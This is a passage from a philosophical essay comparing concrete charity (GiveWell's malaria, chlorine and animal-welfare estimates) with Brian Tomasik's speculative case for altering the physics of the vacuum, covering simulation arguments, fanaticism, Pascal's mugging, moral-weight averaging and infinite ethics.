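GiveWell rounds its estimates of the cost of saving a life up to the nearest $500, because it doesn't think its models can detect smaller differences, and it calls the estimates "often highly uncertain". Vitamin A, the cheapest of the four programmes, also has the weakest evidence. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* rates that evidence as very strong, though results vary between studies, and the evidence for the other three as exceptionally strong.

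The estimate for malaria medicine shows where such numbers come from. According to GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023), one month's treatment in Nigeria costs $1.37 and a child receives 4.4 of them on average, which comes to about $6. Roughly 70 per cent of malaria deaths happen in the months when the charity gives out the medicine, and the medicine reduces deaths by 46 per cent. It therefore prevents

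0.70 × 0.46 ≈ 32 per cent

of a year's malaria deaths among treated children. Suppose that 6 in every 1,000 children would otherwise die of malaria that year. Treating 1,000 children then costs about $6,000 and saves about two of them, which matches GiveWell's figure of $3,000 per life in Nigeria. (The 6 is only an illustration, and GiveWell also adjusts for money that other funders would have given.)

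In 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) compared GiveWell's grants with its own. Its estimates of how much GiveWell's grants achieve were on average 1.11 times GiveWell's estimates. This suggests the modelling is sound, although two models that rely on the same data can give similar results and both be wrong.

In total, GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025 and expects this to save 86,000 lives, or one for about every $5,000. GiveWell reports that about 71 per cent of the money went to programmes not in the table, such as treating malnutrition and syphilis.

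A donor's gift may achieve less than the average gift. In an example from GiveWell, $1 million buys nets for the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. Another $2 million buys nets for areas where malaria is rarer and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. A donor who gives after the first $1 million is spent pays $8,000 per life saved. And if she gives $50 to a programme that GiveWell would have funded anyway, she frees $50 for the next programme on its list. This is a mild version of the objection that chance would eventually change the vacuum without us, because the donor's money still does some good elsewhere.

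### From dollars to welfare

In March 2024 GiveWell made a grant of $9.9 million for malaria medicine in Borno, a state in Nigeria, at about $3,500 per life saved. That comes to roughly 2,800 lives. If each child lives for another 60 years, and we count an ordinary year of human life as one unit of welfare, the grant produces

2,800 lives × 60 years × 1 = 168,000 units

or about 0.017 units per dollar. The 60 years are an assumption, and so is the idea that all those years are equally good. The 1 is the moral weight of a human, which is easy to overlook because nobody disputes it.

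It becomes important once we compare children with other animals. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, calculates the value of an experience as

sentience × intensity × duration

where "sentience" plays the role of moral weight. As an example he gives a human a sentience of 1 and a fly 0.01.

Cage-free campaigns try to persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Suppose that each dollar lets 10 hens spend a year outside a cage, and that this makes the year better by 0.2 of whatever a good hen-year is worth. If a hen has a moral weight of w, the campaign produces 10 × 0.2 × w = 2w units per dollar. It beats the malaria grant if

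2w > 0.017, or w > 0.0085

So even the weight in Tomasik's fly example would be enough to rank hens first. If each dollar helped only one hen, w would have to be above 0.085. Someone could check the number of hens by visiting farms, but could not determine w that way.

Shrimp require another uncertain number, the probability that they feel anything. A charity can provide farmers with machines that stun shrimp electrically before slaughter, so that they don't die slowly while conscious. Imagine that a dollar's worth of stunning spares 1,000 shrimp ten minutes each of suffering. Together that is only about 0.019 years, so the result depends heavily on how bad those minutes are. If they are 100 times as intense as a shrimp's ordinary experience, shrimp have a moral weight of 0.01, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they are sentient, the expected benefit is

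0.3 × 0.01 × 100 × 0.019 ≈ 0.006 units

or about a third of what a dollar achieves against malaria. Raising the probability to 90 per cent would produce a tie. (All the figures for hens and shrimp here are invented, and serve only to show which numbers the answer depends on.)

Nobody has yet measured how much welfare work benefits AI systems, and nobody can estimate it even roughly. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let some of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. Engineers can count how often a model does this, but they can't tell whether it spares the model any distress, because they don't know whether the model can feel distress.

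### A difference of degree

Much of this work therefore shares a weakness with the case for physics. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik suggests spending 10 per cent of his resources on suffering that is clearly important, such as that of higher animals. Another 25 per cent would go to insects and other creatures "whose sentience is more questionable but whose numbers imply vast importance", and 40 per cent to digital minds in the far future. He would help insects because he thinks great numbers can make up for doubtful sentience, and he cares about electrons for the same reason.

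But the doubts about shrimp are much smaller, and evidence can reduce them. A biologist can study a shrimp's nervous system, or test whether an injured shrimp protects its wound and stops doing so after a painkiller. We also know which outcome to aim for. If shrimp can suffer, a quick death is almost certainly better for them than a slow one, whereas nobody knows whether an electron would prefer to be near other electrons or far away.

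Concrete work also appeals to people with very different moral views. A utilitarian may value a child's future happiness, while a follower of Kant may see a duty to rescue her. Fewer people care about hens, but someone who thinks hens matter far less than humans can still oppose cages because she dislikes cruelty. The agreement isn't complete. A child who survives will probably eat animals, and someone who gives those animals a high moral weight might not welcome that. Still, concrete work has broader appeal than deliberately changing the vacuum, which would horrify nearly everyone.

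### Discovering mistakes

Concrete work can fail badly too. In January 2022 GiveWell recommended a grant of about $65 million to Evidence Action, a charity that installs chlorine dispensers beside wells and other rural water sources in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. By the end of 2023 the charity was maintaining about 53,000 dispensers, slightly more than planned, according to GiveWell's *Lookback*. But GiveWell's *Following the Data on Dispensers for Safe Water* describes an independent survey of Uganda and Malawi that put the number of users at roughly 2 million, not the 5 million previously thought.

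Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* explains how the charity had misled itself. Its own staff collected the data, and its samples tended to leave out households that had never used chlorine or had stopped. Supervisors followed up with 5 to 10 per cent of the households by phone, but this only confirmed that staff had followed the procedure. GiveWell adds that testers judged chlorine levels by matching water samples to a colour wheel, so wishful thinking could influence the readings. About 30 per cent of the dispensers in the independent survey had no chlorine, and some families didn't use it even when it was available.

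The charity then recalculated the cost of preventing the loss of one year of life to death or illness, for which its limit was $690. The cost in Malawi was $1,061, so it is closing the programme there over 24 months. It is keeping 55 per cent of its dispensers in Uganda, where the cost is $618 and it expects to prevent about 280 child deaths a year. The Life You Can Save's *Impact Report 2025* gives a much lower average cost of $100 for the health charities it recommends. But The Life You Can Save also raises money for those charities, and what happened with the dispensers is a good reason to want an independent check.

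Sometimes an independent check isn't possible. Childs (2026), in *How one organization is trying to close the funding gap*, followed GiveWell as it considered funding a medical charity in Cameroon that had lost its American government funding. The charity's figures for lives saved looked implausibly high, but GiveWell couldn't send researchers to verify them because of the conflict there, and displaced patients didn't always return for check-ups. A hospital director then told GiveWell that losing the charity would be a catastrophe, and GiveWell approved $1.9 million. He may well have been right, but the charity supplied staff to his hospital, so his testimony was much weaker evidence than a survey would have been.

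Correcting the mistake about dispensers took years, and hundreds of thousands of people who do use them will lose access. But researchers could test the water, and the charity could move its effort elsewhere. After a change to the vacuum, even a survivor would have no known way to measure whether the vacuum was better off.

### Knock-on effects

The gap in scale between changing physics and helping minds looks overwhelming partly because we have counted only the direct effects of concrete work. A campaign for hens might also lead a government to pass an animal welfare law, or make people more willing to take the interests of unfamiliar minds seriously. Those effects could outlast the hens by centuries. Tomasik argues that no charity is 10^30 times more important than another, because every short-term action also affects the far future.

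Let B be the value of what a project achieves when it aims directly at the far future. Suppose that a hen campaign has direct benefits worth A, and also happens to achieve a fraction k of what the other project does. The other project is then better by a factor of

B ÷ (A + kB)

which can't exceed 1/k. If k is one in a million, the far-future project is at most a million times as good, even if B is as large as Tomasik's 10^(10^(10^56)).

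This could apply to physics too. If people who learn to care about hens are slightly more likely to have descendants who care about the vacuum, the campaign contributes to whatever those descendants achieve. But the chain of influence is very long, and k might be zero or negative. If the descendants chose livelier physics with more suffering, someone who cares only about suffering should regret the campaign. The formula also limits the gap without closing it, and an advantage of a million would normally be decisive.

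### If our world is a simulation

Tomasik's 2016 paper offers a different reason to doubt that the far future dominates everything we do now. It starts from Bostrom's suggestion that civilisations with enormous computers might simulate worlds like ours, so that most people who believe they live on the original Earth are wrong. The argument has five steps:

1. Some civilisations that spread through space will simulate planets that are about to do the same, perhaps to study how civilisations develop.
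2. Most of these simulations will be short. To simulate a computer the size of a planet, a civilisation would probably need a real one at least as large, so simulating a long future would cost too much.
3. Many simulations will contain copies of you that make the same choices as you do, so you should choose as if you were deciding for all of them.
4. If you help someone now, your copies do too, and the same good deed happens in every simulation.
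5. If you work for the far future instead, only your unsimulated copies achieve anything, because the simulated worlds end too soon.

Let E be the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two, and N the amount that an average civilisation goes on to produce, both measured in years of human life. If civilisations devote a share F of N to simulating planets like ours, there are NF/E simulated Earths for each real one. The value of short-term help across all of them is proportional to

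S = E × (1 + NF/E) = E + NF

Work for the far future counts only on the real Earth, where its value is proportional to

L = N × T × D

Here T is how much more it matters to influence a year of future experience, which might be more intense or easier to control. D is a discount for how much harder it is to help people in the far future. Dividing L by S gives

L/S = TD ÷ (E/N + F)

Tomasik thinks E/N may be below 10^-30. For D he uses 10^-3. One factor of 10 comes from uncertainty about whether an action will help or harm, since he might be 75 per cent confident about its short-term effect but only 53 per cent confident about the far future. He adds a factor of 100 because later generations may undo our work. He sets T at 10^4, in case a small part of future experience is extraordinarily intense, and F at 10^-6. The far future then comes out ahead by

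10^4 × 10^-3 ÷ 10^-6 = 10^7

Without any simulations, the same figures would give about 10^31. The argument therefore reduces the advantage of work for the far future by a factor of 10^24, but that work still looks ten million times better.

Assuming an even larger future never raises L/S above TD/F, because a larger N means more simulations as well as more at stake. But L/S is very sensitive to F. Tomasik says F could be close to 100 per cent or below 10^-15, and between those extremes L/S runs from 10 to 10^16. He doesn't need to be confident that we are simulated, because if there is only a 1 per cent chance that simulations are common, L/S rises to roughly 10^9, still far below 10^31.

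Concrete work loses some of its advantage if the simulations are incomplete. The economist Robin Hanson imagines one that contains only a single party and the people visible from the building. A guest who gave money for malaria medicine in Nigeria would help nobody, because the simulation would not include Nigeria. Tomasik, however, expects that simulating everyone at once would often be easier than faking the people at the edges.

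He worries more about what simulators would do with spare computing power. Suppose each simulated Earth has 10,000 years of wild-animal experience for every year of human experience, and people there reduce the amount of wild-animal experience by 90 per cent. If the simulators use the spare power to run more Earths, they can run about 9.99 times as many, so total wild-animal experience falls by only about 0.1 per cent. They might use the power for something else, but anyone trying to prevent suffering by reducing the number of animals has reason to be concerned. The problem is smaller for saving children or improving hens' lives, because neither depends on reducing the number of minds.

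Some people also think that a thousand identical copies of a good experience are worth little more than one, so they should find the whole argument unconvincing. Tomasik replies that in an infinite universe every possible experience probably happens somewhere already, so if they were right, it would hardly matter whether we hurt anyone.

### What simulations do to the case for physics

Tomasik then points out that suffering in physics could make the far future dominate again. He writes that, as long as we care enough about physics, no number of repeated good deeds could match the effect if somebody could permanently change physics in a way that wouldn't happen naturally for an immense time.

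The reason is that L/S stays limited only because more computing means more copies, whereas the vacuum's lifetime doesn't depend on computing. All the simulated Earths run on computers within the 10^200 years that Tomasik allows for minds, so his comparison between years of minds and years of vacuum already includes them. If the vacuum stays active for 10^(10^(10^56)) years, repeating every good deed 10^24 times doesn't change the result of that comparison.

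It makes a large difference if the vacuum becomes still and only matter counts. Without simulations, improving the welfare of the 10^78 atoms in reachable stars came ahead of doing the same for ten billion people if w, an atom's importance compared with a person's, was above 10^-68. On Tomasik's figures there are about 10^24 simulated Earths for each real one. If the work for people happens on all of them and the work for atoms on only one, the threshold becomes

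w × 10^78 > 10^10 × 10^24, or w > 10^-44

The work for atoms would count only once because the makers of a simulation may compute atoms only where someone looks. They would have no reason to compute empty space after everyone had died. Setting off vacuum decay in such a world might only end the program.

Tomasik replies on his website, Reducing Suffering, that the universe containing the computers presumably has plenty of real physics. We might influence it if our choices match those of people living there, or if they read our ethical arguments. He admits that we would have far less influence this way than if we lived in that universe. He also allows in his 2016 paper that our world might have no unsimulated counterpart, in which case we may have no influence. Our world's laws of physics might even differ from those outside.

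If we live in a simulation and the universe running it has different laws of physics, our estimates of how long empty space lasts would describe only the simulation. The real vacuum might decay much sooner, or never have been active. Work for simulated minds depends much less on what lies outside. If simulated children can suffer, medicine that prevents their malaria helps them whatever the outside laws are.

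## Should a tiny probability of an enormous stake decide?

The case for trying to change long-run physics fails if empty space becomes still, if electrons have no welfare, or if our world is a simulation that will soon end. Someone who compares expected values can accept that one of these is probably true and still give changing physics priority over improving the welfare of minds.

Suppose a donor has $5,000. She can save a child, who will live for another 60 years, or she can support work that has a probability p of permanently improving the vacuum. Assume that a year of the improvement is worth only 10^-100 of a year of human life, and that the vacuum decays after 10^920 years. The physics work has the higher expected value if

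p × 10^-100 × 10^920 > 60, or p > 6 × 10^-819

The earlier chain of six one-in-a-thousand steps had a probability of 10^-18, which is higher than the required probability. If the vacuum instead lasts for Tomasik's 10^(10^(10^56)) years, the required probability falls to roughly 1 in 10^(10^(10^56)).

If value has no upper limit, then for every probability above zero there is some prize big enough to outweigh saving the child.

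### Pascal's mugging

The best-known illustration of the problem is Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with something far better. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise and raises the offer to match. If Pascal says one in a quadrillion, the mugger can promise a thousand quadrillion happy days of life. The expected value is then 1,000 happy days, so Pascal should hand over his wallet.

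Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. If he thinks the mugger is at most a tenth as likely to keep a promise ten times as large, raising the offer tenfold doesn't increase its expected value.

This reply is less effective against the case for physics, because nobody chose the vacuum's lifetime to overcome a skeptic's doubts. Tomasik's estimate may well be wrong, but to offset the size of the stake, a skeptic would have to give the estimate a probability about as small as the one calculated above. It's hard to see what could justify so much confidence that a common view in cosmology is false.

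### The case for fanaticism

Most philosophers who discuss fanaticism reject it, but *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that rejecting it has worse consequences than accepting it. The paper's main example is a donor with $2,000. One charity would certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. Another studies how to build computers from positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. In the unlikely case that the universe has the right structure, such computers might run blissful minds forever. A fanatic will fund the research even if the donation has only a 1 in 10^100 chance of bringing this about.

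People often accept such verdicts only because they follow from maximising expected value. Wilkinson wants to show that fanaticism is hard to avoid even without that rule. One of his arguments, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, goes as follows:

1. Start with an option that saves one life for certain.
2. Compare it with a 99.9999 per cent chance of saving 10^10 lives. This seems better, because the number of lives is vastly larger and the risk of failure is tiny.
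3. Now reduce the chance by another millionth of its value, and raise the number of lives to 10^(10^10). This seems better again.
4. Keep going. After about 21 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion.
5. If each option is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first.

Step 5 relies on transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The earlier steps assume that a large enough prize can always make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. Wilkinson admits that a reader might prefer to reject that assumption, so he also tries to show the problems that rejecting it would cause.

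One problem with rejecting fanaticism concerns scale. Suppose you think a 90 per cent chance of saving two people is better than saving one for certain. Wilkinson argues that you should then prefer a 90 per cent chance of saving 2,000 to saving 1,000 for certain, since each life counts as much as any other. He shows that people who reject fanaticism must either let such preferences change when both numbers of lives are multiplied by the same amount, or let an arbitrarily small difference in probability matter more than an astronomical number of lives.

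But the rule is less obvious for very large stakes. If it applies to everyone alive, someone who accepts the bet on two people should also accept a 10 per cent risk of human extinction in order to double the population. Many people would refuse, partly because extinction would destroy more than the lives of those now living, but perhaps also because they think risks become less acceptable when there is more to lose.

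Another of Wilkinson's arguments concerns events that nobody can change. A donor prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving an enormous number. She cares about the total value of the world, and her uncertainty about that total is greater because she doesn't know how much happiness and suffering there was in the ancient Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation that archaeologists still know little about. Wilkinson proves that if her uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the long shot gives her a better chance of reaching any given total, so she should take it. But she knows that if she first found out exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, she would go back to saving the one life, whatever she learned. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational.

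But the argument requires extraordinarily wide uncertainty. In the distributions he mentions, the true value of the past has an even chance of differing from the central estimate by at least a billion lives, and no total is too large to be possible. Nobody is that uncertain about a Bronze Age civilisation, but someone who suspects that atoms have welfare might be that uncertain about distant galaxies. The argument should therefore trouble her more than most people.

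### Can we trust our intuitions about long shots?

The simplest objection to fanaticism is that it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are good reasons to distrust our intuitions, but they don't show that we should multiply a probability of 10^-818 by the stake and follow the result.

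The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to maximising expected value because we only live once. The approach works well for a gambler who makes the same bet millions of times, because her wins and losses average out. A person with one life can't make a one-in-a-billion bet often enough to expect a win. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions, so their low-probability bets can average out even if each person makes only a few.

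That answer works for independent bets, such as a thousand laboratories each testing a different unlikely drug. Donors who try to improve the vacuum would mostly be making the same bet. If electrons have no welfare, or empty space becomes still, they all lose, however many of them there are.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, treat a similar series of trades as a paradox. Someone on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of 10 years, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by 10 and reduce the chance of getting them by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 trades she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years, with less than one chance in 10^21 that it works, and she dies that night.

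Every trade looked like an improvement, but she has clearly made a terrible mistake. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory about the value of uncertain prospects must accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

- A reckless theory implies that she did nothing wrong, because a sufficiently large prize makes up for any chance above zero.
- A timid theory implies that she should have refused one of the trades, even if the devil had offered an unlimited number of years in return for a minute loss of probability.
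- An intransitive theory implies that every trade was an improvement, although the last ticket is no better than the first.

Someone who accepts intransitivity might pay to swap the last ticket for the first and then want to start trading again, so the devil could charge a small fee each time around. Beckstead and Thomas leave intransitivity to others and focus on recklessness and timidity.

Recklessness is the choice that favours physics, but it has strange results even when no one is trying to change the vacuum. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Its expected value is

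½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. A player who maximises expected value therefore prefers the gamble to anything she could actually win from it. If she plays once and wins a trillion units, she'll want to swap her winnings for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who is reckless faces a similar problem, even without using expected value.

A reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite prize to a certain finite one. A reckless donor would therefore ignore Tomasik's finite figure for the vacuum's lifetime and look for the best chance of an infinite prize, perhaps by funding positronium computers or by accepting Pascal's wager in the hope of heaven.

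### Limiting how much anything can be worth

One way to avoid recklessness is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose that no outcome can be worth more than saving 10^15 lives, and that a donor has a 10^-18 chance of improving the vacuum. The most she can expect to achieve is

10^-18 × 10^15 = 0.001 lives

so she should help the child. But if the limit is 10^30 lives, the same chance could be worth up to 10^12 lives. The limit blocks the case for physics only if it is low enough, and nobody has a principled way of choosing it.

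A limit also leads to odd choices in ordinary gambles. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that 10^10 years of happy life are already very close to the limit, and compare two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives 10^10 happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. With the limit, the extra second can matter more than the extra years, so the first gamble may be better.

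The limit is even harder to defend for suffering, which is Tomasik's main concern. It implies that once there is enough suffering in the world, another trillion victims make things hardly any worse. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, an extra year of bad life doesn't seem to become less bad because there have been many others like it.

A donor might adopt a limit on value so that enormous stakes don't outweigh concrete work, but the limit could make concrete work nearly worthless if the world is already close to it. How close the world is may also depend on things we can't affect. If a great deal of good has happened in remote galaxies, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might add almost nothing. If every atom has a little positive welfare, the universe might already be so near the limit that saving a child would hardly matter.

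### Ignoring very small probabilities

A more direct solution is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. This would justify refusing Pascal's mugger, and it would also defeat the case for physics if the donor's chance of success fell below the threshold.

The rule of ignoring tiny probabilities is hard to state properly, because we can divide any outcome into less likely ones. If the devil offers an even chance of ten happy years, those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a minute probability, and ignoring each of them would mean ignoring the whole even chance. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better rule, which is to set aside the best and worst extremes of the whole range of outcomes and use them only to break ties.

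However, any fixed threshold creates a sudden jump in how we value chances. Say the threshold is one in 100,000. A probability just below that of creating 10^80 good lives would be no better than a probability just above it of creating one good life. The rule also conflicts with how we think about small donations. If $5,500 saves a life, a five-cent gift has about a one in 110,000 chance of saving one. The rule treats that gift as worthless, yet 110,000 people who each gave five cents could together expect to save a life.

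Petra Kosonen argues that people can discount small probabilities and still have reason to care about the far future (*Summary*, an overview of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*). This seems plausible for work such as preventing nuclear war, where many people acting together may noticeably change the probability of disaster. It's less plausible for changing physics, because nobody knows whether any number of people could make success likely enough not to be discounted.

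Beckstead and Thomas have another argument against timidity, separate from the devil's trades. In it, a machine has a 10 per cent chance of switching on, and it saves 1,000 people if it does. Engineers modify it so that, when it switches on, it has a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people and otherwise saves 999. They modify it again so that it saves either 100,000 people or 998, with the same odds. After 1,000 modifications, it saves either 10^1,003 people or nobody when it switches on.

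Each modification is clearly an improvement, since it loses at most one life and will probably save ten times as many people. But the chance that the machine saves anyone has fallen from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, so a timid theory can imply that the final machine is no better than the original, however many people it might save. This is the strongest argument here for accepting recklessness, because each modification is hard to reject.

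A donor may not be sure whether to be reckless or timid. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if she handles this doubt by maximising expected utility across the theories, even a slight belief in recklessness will make her reckless, because the reckless theory has so much more at stake. But she can do that calculation only if she can measure the theories' stakes on one scale.

### The two-envelopes problem

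The difficulty of finding such a scale resembles an old puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as another, and you choose one at random. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, so its expected value is

½ × 2x + ½ × x/2 = 1.25x

Swapping gains nothing on average. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, swapping either gains $10 or loses $10. The apparent case for swapping fails because x stands for different amounts in the two cases, and the same reasoning would apply equally if you had chosen the other envelope.

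Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* applies the puzzle to moral weight, including that of fundamental physics. Suppose there are 10^80 atoms and 10^10 humans, and someone thinks it equally likely that an atom is worth 10^-60 or 10^-90 of a human. She can do the sum with a human as the unit or with an atom as the unit:

| Unit and group | If an atom is worth 10^-60 of a human | If an atom is worth 10^-90 of a human | Average, to the nearest power of ten |
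|---|---|---|---|
| Human units: all atoms | 10^20 | 10^-10 | 10^20 |
| Human units: all humans | 10^10 | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| Atom units: all atoms | 10^80 | 10^80 | 10^80 |
| Atom units: all humans | 10^70 | 10^100 | 10^100 |

Atoms outweigh humans by about 10^20 to 10^10 if she measures value in human units, but humans outweigh atoms by about 10^100 to 10^80 if she measures it in atom units, even though her beliefs are the same.

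With money, we can settle the matter by counting in dollars. Tomasik thinks something similar is possible when the doubt is about facts. For example, someone who measures pleasure by the activity of certain neurons, but is unsure how active those neurons are in elephants, can average the possibilities on that single scale.

Tomasik thinks this fails if the doubt is about values. Each moral view has its own scale, and multiplying all its numbers by 1,000 wouldn't change which acts it favours. But it would change the average of two views, and could reverse the result. No multiplier is correct, so no average is either. Tomasik regards panpsychism as a moral attitude, so he rejects the simple wager that physics should come first because it would matter so much if panpsychism were true. Someone who rejects panpsychism gives atoms no value, so if value is measured in atoms, humans matter infinitely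 more to her, and she has an equally good wager in favour of humans. Tomasik would rather let the different views bargain over his resources in a moral parliament.

The choice of unit doesn't matter to someone who has already settled on a moral weight. If she is sure that an atom is worth 10^-60 of a human, atoms take priority whichever unit she uses. If the vacuum stays active for 10^(10^(10^56)) years, the choice doesn't matter to people who are unsure either, because a weight of 10^-90 favors changing physics just as a weight of 10^-60 does. It still matters to anyone who thinks the right weight might be exactly zero.

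### Can we fix the unit?

Someone who believes consciousness is a matter of fact can reply that averaging is legitimate. She still needs a unit for the average, and there is a good argument for using human welfare.

*The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* defends the research organisation Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much various animals matter. It argues that we know from experience how bad human pain is, and that a pricked finger hurts just as much whether elephants feel more than we do or less. On this view, we should hold the value of humans fixed and let the value of elephants vary. Averaging in elephant units is a mistake because the value of that unit would change from one possibility to the other.

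Applying this to atoms would favour the human units and put atoms first. But Rethink Priorities assumes a single moral theory, in which only pleasure and pain matter, and it uses brains and behaviour as evidence of how much animals feel. The post warns against simply extending the method to non-biological systems. An atom has no brain, and its behaviour gives us no way to choose between 10^-60 and 10^-90.

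Using human units also brings back the original problem with tiny probabilities. Suppose our person adds a one-in-a-million chance that an atom is worth 10^-40 of a human. That possibility alone contributes

10^-6 × 10^-40 × 10^80 = 10^34

human units, far more than the 10^20 she had before. The most extreme weight she takes seriously decides the result, and she has hardly any evidence about it.

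### Rival wagers

On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives another objection to his own argument. People can invent countless wagers like the one on panpsychism, each making some unlikely consideration seem to outweigh everything else. He thinks nobody should take such wagers at face value, because a new discovery or a new wager can reverse the conclusion. For the same reason, he thinks it's important to keep track of how much we don't know.

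Some of these wagers favour minds. Perhaps moral weight grows so steeply with the number of neurons that a person with 0.00001 per cent more neurons than anyone else would matter more than everyone else combined. On that view, the best use of resources might be to build one gigantic brain. Tomasik also discusses infinite computation. In one theoretical arrangement of space and time, a computer runs forever and sends its answer to an observer for whom only a finite time passes. Physicists haven't completely ruled this out, though the known examples look physically dubious.

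Such possibilities weaken the comparison between years of minds and years of vacuum. Tomasik's ratio assumes that computation ends within 10^200 years, but he allows that some strange scenario might let it continue as long as the vacuum does. Let q be the probability of this, and Y the number of years the vacuum stays active. The expected number of years with minds is then at least qY, so the ratio becomes at most

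Y ÷ qY = 1/q

A donor who takes tiny probabilities seriously when they favour physics has to do the same when they favour minds. If q is 10^-100, the vacuum has at most 10^100 times as many expected years as minds do, however large Y is. Someone who values a year of vacuum at less than 10^-100 of a year of civilisation should therefore put minds first. If we count space as well as time, the vacuum's advantage could be larger, unless minds could spread as space expanded.

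Tomasik still thinks his wager is less random than most. He says that, unlike a mugger's promise, it follows from views he already held for other reasons, namely his form of panpsychism, the most widely accepted account of the universe's future, and the belief that larger amounts of suffering matter more.

This is a good reason for Tomasik to take his wager more seriously than the mugger's, but it works only for people who share his starting points. A devout reader could defend Pascal's original wager in the same way, because heaven follows from her other beliefs. This reason also doesn't address the wager on endless minds, which relies on much of the same physics.

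### When the totals are infinite

So far the stakes have been finite, but the vacuum may last forever. If it always contains one unit of suffering a year, the total is

1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

If the future contains infinite suffering, halving the suffering in every year leaves the total infinite, and so does saving a child. If the future also contains infinite happiness, the net total is ∞ − ∞, which has no definite value. Shulman's doubt about whether laboratory universes make a difference is an example of this problem.

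Ordinary expected value can't be used to compare a donor's options if there is even a small chance of an infinite future. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the future contains a finite amount of suffering and a 1 per cent chance that it contains an infinite amount. The expected total is then infinite whether she improves the vacuum, buys malaria nets or does nothing.

One proposed repair is to compare running totals. A project that permanently halved the vacuum's suffering, from one unit a year to half a unit, would prevent half a unit every year. Saving a child who lives for 60 good years adds about 60 units in total, so the project would pull ahead after 120 years and stay ahead. This method very strongly favours changing physics, because even an improvement of 10^-1,000 units a year would eventually overtake the child's 60 if it lasted forever.

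Running totals have to follow some order, though, and space has no obvious one. One view, expansionism, starts from a place and adds up the value inside a growing sphere around it. Suppose a universe has infinitely many happy planets and infinitely many miserable ones. If the sphere always contains about two happy planets for every miserable one, the universe looks infinitely good. Rearranging the same planets can make it look infinitely bad without changing anyone's life.

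A good reason not to compare the average over all of space instead is that, if space is infinite, saving a child wouldn't change that average. The region that a civilisation can reach would be a zero share of the whole, so changing the vacuum there wouldn't change the average either.

Another repair gives each year slightly less weight than the one before, to allow for the chance that everything ends. If that chance is δ a year, a steady one unit of suffering a year adds up to 1/δ units instead of infinity. An improvement of a units a year that begins after T years is worth about

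a × e^(−δT) ÷ δ

If the long empty stage begins after T = 10^200 years and δ is 10^-300, an improvement to that stage counts for about 10^300 years, which is 10^100 times as long as Tomasik allows for minds. If δ is instead 10^-20, the factor e^(−δT) is about e^(−10^180), so the empty stage counts for practically nothing.

Nobody knows the true value of δ, and a 1 per cent chance that it is exactly zero makes the expected total infinite again. A donor could avoid this by choosing a value on moral grounds. But then suffering would count for less simply because it is in the distant future, and her choice between 10^-20 and 10^-300 could decide whether she put minds or physics first.

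## Does anyone know which way to push, and how should effort be divided?

Someone can accept that physics matters enormously and still see no reason to work on it, because they don't know which changes would help. Tomasik himself argued in 2006 that nobody knows what it is like to be a rock or a pool of water. We therefore can't tell whether creating asteroids would add happiness or misery to the universe, so perhaps we should expect the change in welfare to be zero. A commenter on Felicifia, an online forum, took the same view of plants and grains of sand.

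Suppose that a change to the vacuum would make things either better or worse by an amount V, with equal probability. Its expected value is

½ × V + ½ × (−V) = 0

The answer is zero however large V is, so the vacuum's enormous lifetime no longer helps the case for physics.

Tomasik now thinks this conclusion is premature, because further thought might break the tie. He finds it suspiciously convenient to stop before then, and suspects he did so himself because basic physics felt too abstract to engage his empathy.

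He is right about research. Suppose researchers have a probability a of identifying the better direction, and a future civilisation follows their advice. The expected gain is

a × V − (1 − a) × V = (2a − 1)V

If a is only 0.51, this is 0.02V, which is still enormous if V is enormous. So although the claim that our ignorance cancels out is a good reason not to alter the vacuum today, it gives us little reason not to study it.

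However, a has to be above ½, and nobody has described the evidence that would raise it. An electron's behaviour is as consistent with pleasure as with pain, and thinking about the same behaviour for longer won't change that. Objecting that it is convenient to stop doesn't help either, because a person with a selfish motive for stopping can still be right to stop. People who enjoy elegant theories also have a motive to keep looking, and Tomasik worries about enjoying such theories while animals are being eaten alive.

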